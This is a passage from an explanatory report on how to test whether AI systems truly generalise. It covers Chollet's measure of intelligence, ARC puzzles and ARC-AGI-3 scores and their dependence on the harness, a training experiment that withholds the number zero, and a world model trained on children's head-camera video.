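| Slow learner with the same prior knowledge | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| System with most of the solution built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

An ordinary test would rank them equal. The formula puts the system with the built-in solution last, although it needed the least training.

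One objection is that nobody can calculate these numbers. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, and Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical. He advises comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, which is hard to do with a person and a language model trained on much of the internet. The model would not score lower just because it was trained on so much text, since *P* counts only information relevant to the task, but someone would have to know which information was relevant.

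Another objection concerns the word "efficiency". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. One speaker asks what efficiency means in the definition. Chollet's formula counts only information, though his paper lists computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives. A system that learns a game in fifty moves is therefore efficient by this measure even if it uses thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The ranking of systems also depends on which tasks the tester includes and how they are weighted. Chollet accepts this, and argues that people can sensibly assess only the range of human tasks.

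### A puzzle with three demonstrations

Chollet's practical proposal was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs. The puzzle below is invented but follows the rule of one of Chollet's examples. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

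```
Pair 1    Input           Output
          R . . . B       . . . R B
          . . . . .       . . . . .
```

Pair 2    Input           Output
          . R .           . . .
          . . .           . . .
          . . .           . R .
          . B .           . B .

In Pair 3, the input and output grids each have three rows and five columns, and the top row contains only dots. In the input, each of the other two rows has a B in the first two columns, an R in the last column and dots between them. The output is the same except that each R is in the third column, next to the Bs, and the last two columns contain dots.

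Test      Input           Output
          . B B .         ?
          . . . .
          . . . .
          . R R .
          . R . .
```

The red shape slides towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer moves red up two rows. Pair 1 also fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but pair 2 does not. No pair shows red moving up, so a solver that had learned a separate rule for each direction would fail.

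This is a three-shot test, counting each demonstration pair as one shot, and it includes no description of the task. Guessing won't work because the solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its size. Even if the solver knows the size is 4 × 5, ten possible colours allow 10²⁰ answers, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

ARC controls for experience by fixing the number of demonstrations. Chollet controls for prior knowledge by listing what the puzzles assume, which is roughly what psychologists think infants start with: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that neither a system nor its developer could have seen them.

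Chollet did not measure the generalisation difficulty (*GD*) of the puzzles, and the invented puzzle shows why the formula suits them poorly. "Slide red towards blue until they touch" is probably close to the shortest program that fits the three demonstrations, and it also solves the test. If it is the shortest, *GD* is zero and solving the puzzle earns no credit. Chollet admits that the definition may seem counter-intuitive, but argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than compressing the past. Still, much of what impresses people about solving ARC puzzles is finding the simple rule behind three examples.

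### From demonstrations to exploration

Scores on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. At the end of that year, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best scores it had verified on ARC-AGI-2 were 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a system built around another company's commercial model.

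ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has no demonstrations. The solver plays a turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the winning condition by playing. Chollet suggested something similar in 2019, when he listed ARC's fixed format as a weakness and proposed counting how much feedback a solver needs before it reliably answers correctly.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 had eight to ten levels, and that every level introduced a new mechanic. A player on the last level has therefore practised on all the earlier ones, so only the first level is strictly zero-shot.

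The number of actions is a better shot count. About 500 members of the public played the games before release, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) notes that the scoring penalises extra actions quadratically, so an agent that takes 40 actions on a level with a baseline of 20 gets about a quarter of the credit.

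*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. The table gives some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model.

| Model | Date, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
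| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on games that ARC Prize has not published. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

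In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* complained that ARC-AGI-3 uses a deliberately generic harness, whereas commercial developers adapt a harness to each model's features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

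GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so it should be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

Neither harness gives a model any information about the games, so the difference is in how well the model can use what it has already found out. The adapted score is probably the better measure of whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports both scores and believes that a future system with fully general intelligence should manage with the standard harness.

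The action counts are the strongest evidence. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on 96.0% of levels and, on average, used slightly under half as many actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than machines even after machines could finish the games. By Chollet's standard of information, the model learned each game from less experience than people needed. It did much worse on cost, since the high-effort run cost $18,817, whereas people received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

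ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most of what people have to learn.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping games secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on games of the same kind. ARC Prize has published 25 games, and a developer could commission many more. Suppose a model trains on 5,000 small grid games with hidden rules. A secret game would still have a rule the model had not seen, but the model would have learned what such games tend to contain, such as keys, doors, patrols and counters. Chollet calls handling new cases from a known distribution "local generalisation" and reserves "broad generalisation" for situations that the developer could not foresee. Heavy practice would make a secret game less a test of broad generalisation and more a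 test of local generalisation.

Small systems can do fairly well on the older puzzles through practice or specialisation. *Explore Before You Solve* lists TRM, a system with only 7 million weights, as scoring about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which works on one puzzle at a time, scored about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Neither is a general-purpose model, yet both did at least as well as anything before 2024. Chollet had warned that ARC might be vulnerable to such shortcuts and had planned public competitions to find them.

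Knowledge of the particular game helps even more. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the published games. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A manual leaves a player little to explore, and pre-training text that described a game would have much the same effect. Scores on the published games are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than scores on the unpublished ones.

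ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra does not cover what the model trained on, so we cannot tell how much of its score came from practice. Elsewhere in the table, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which shows that skill at the puzzles does not ensure skill at the games. The jump in scores between July and September could therefore reflect practice at exploring games, better use of memory, a more capable model or all of these.

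Whatever its cause, the result shows that GPT-6 Astra can work out new rules in games of this type from very little play. Showing that it could do the same in any unfamiliar setting would require a test with a different design. Chen and colleagues' few-shot methods also seemed to learn generally until the test changed from everyday objects to birds. In 2019, Chollet proposed training a system on one game, then measuring how much play it needs to learn related games that its developer has never seen.

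### Arithmetic without zero

A researcher who controls the training data can remove the target from it. Zeng and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the number zero. They trained language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, with two to four single digits on the left. No sum had a zero on the left or zero as its answer. The symbol 0 still appeared as the last digit of answers such as 10, and made up 2.5% of the symbols the models learned to produce. The test sums all involved zero, as in 3 − 3 = 0 or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

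The researchers tested four models. Three were the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with 124 million weights, and one had 800,000. Two of the larger models had first been trained on English web text. For one of these, the researchers had removed passages containing digits or mathematical symbols, apart from common dates and times, and written most numbers out as words. That model was much worse at predicting arithmetic than the one trained on unfiltered text, which suggests that the filter worked.

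All four failed. Accuracy on ordinary sums rose and then levelled off, but accuracy on sums with zero showed no sign of improving over 50,000 training steps. The mistakes followed a pattern. In one run, 59% of the wrong answers to sums that should have come to zero were −1. When zero was to the left of the equals sign, about three-quarters of the errors matched the result of reading it as 4 or 5, so that 2 + 6 + 0 came out as 12 or 13.

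Zeng and colleagues then mixed between 1 and 1,024 sums with zero into the training set. The model that had learned English from the filtered text scored above 60% with 64 of these sums and above 90% with 1,024. A model of the same size without any English needed about twice as many. Averaged over five runs, language pre-training reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.2% to 55.9%. Like an equivalent number of shots, this reduction is measured at equal accuracy.

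A shot here is, unusually, an example that the model is trained on many times. The few-shot models trained for 25,000 steps on 64 sums at a time, so each sum in the set of 10,000 came up about 160 times. For a "64-shot" model, the 64 examples therefore appeared about 160 times each, or roughly 10,000 times in total.

The researchers also left out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4, 5 or 6, and worst when it was 0, 1 or 9. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models could interpolate but not extrapolate, since a model can place a missing 5 between its neighbours but has no digit below 0 to use in the same way.

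It is debatable whether this was a fair test of discovering zero. The models had no description of what 0 meant on its own, just as a classifier has no description of "class 17". The use of 0 in 10 is only a weak clue. Two larger open models, with a billion weights each, also failed when the researchers replaced their digits with new symbols. Both had certainly seen arithmetic with zero in pre-training, so their difficulty lay at least partly in connecting a new symbol to a familiar idea. The models were also small by the standards of 2026 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so we can infer little from the experiment about what today's largest models could work out.

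### Learning from children's video

Aw and colleagues kept the training data small enough to describe, instead of removing a concept from it. Their Zero-shot World Model, published in April 2026, learned only from 868 hours of children's head-camera video, without labels or text. In training, it receives one whole frame and a tenth of another frame from 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model needs the few patches of the second mainly to infer what moved.

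The researchers then get the model to do other tasks by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they paint a white dot on it, run the model with and without the dot, and find where the two predictions differ most. To judge depth, they do the same with images from two side-by-side cameras, because nearer points shift more between the two views. They outline objects with the patch-shifting procedure described earlier.

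The table gives results for the version with 170 million weights. The third column shows results from the same trained model with a simpler procedure, which matches each patch to the patch with the most similar internal features.

| Task | Zero-shot procedure | Feature matching | A strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 61.6% | 52.6% | 62.5% (DPFlow, trained with labels) |
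| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 87.2% | 100% (FoundationStereo, trained with labels) |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline) | 49.6% | 41.7% | 56.8% (DINOv3, with feature matching) |

The choice of procedure changes the score by seven to nine points on every task, with no change to the weights. In this report's terms, that difference is the effect of a better task description.

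Aw and colleagues use these results to criticise looser uses of "zero-shot". They object that vision researchers use the term for a model that was trained on a task with labels and then moved to a new dataset. They also argue that many supposedly zero-shot language tasks are "basically interpolations of the training distribution", because the training text is so vast. They define a zero-shot model as one that has had no training on the task and no examples of it, though it may have instructions. They count their procedures as instructions, and say that any system needs some help of this kind to know what to do.

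The definition is stricter than most, but it allows two tests that resemble the training task. The model was trained to fill in a later frame from a few patches, which already requires it to follow motion, so tracking a point is similar to its training. The physics test is even closer, because the model sees where a hand has moved and has to predict the rest of the frame, which is the training task with new scenes. Near-perfect scores on the physics test show that the model generalises to new scenes, but not to a new task.

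The other gap is that the designers knew the task of outlining objects, although the network had never encountered it. They wrote a procedure for the task that shifts patches by 25 to 35 pixels in eight directions, so in Chollet's terms the network's success is system-centric rather than developer-aware. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children similar procedures. If so, the network is still a fair model of a child.

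### What each method can prove

| Method | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret puzzles (ARC) | memorised answers | practice on similar puzzles |
| A withheld concept (zero) | practice with the concept, if the filter works | whether larger models would behave the same way |
| A small, known training set (children's video) | labelled examples and written descriptions of the task | overlap between the training task and the test, and designers' knowledge of the test |

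Testing with secret puzzles is the only one of these methods that outsiders can use on the strongest commercial models, because it needs no access to the training data. It resembles testing on questions written after a training cutoff, but testers do not need to know the cutoff date. Its weakness is that testers have to keep writing new puzzles, because a popular test gives developers a reason to train their models for it, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the puzzles to its provider.

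Withholding a concept from training gives the best evidence about causes. Zeng and colleagues could add examples of zero back one at a time and watch accuracy rise, so they know what their models had lacked. But a filter can leave traces of a concept. For example, the text from which these models learned English still contained dates and the word "nothing". In a similar but larger experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed artwork from CLIP's training pictures, and their model kept some ability to recognise it.

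Training a model on a small, known dataset provides evidence about where an ability can come from. If 868 hours of unlabelled video are enough for a model to learn to judge depth, labels are not necessary for that ability. But such a model can't show how a system trained on most of the internet would handle something new. Testing that would require withholding a concept from a frontier model's training data, and only the companies that hold the data could run the experiment.
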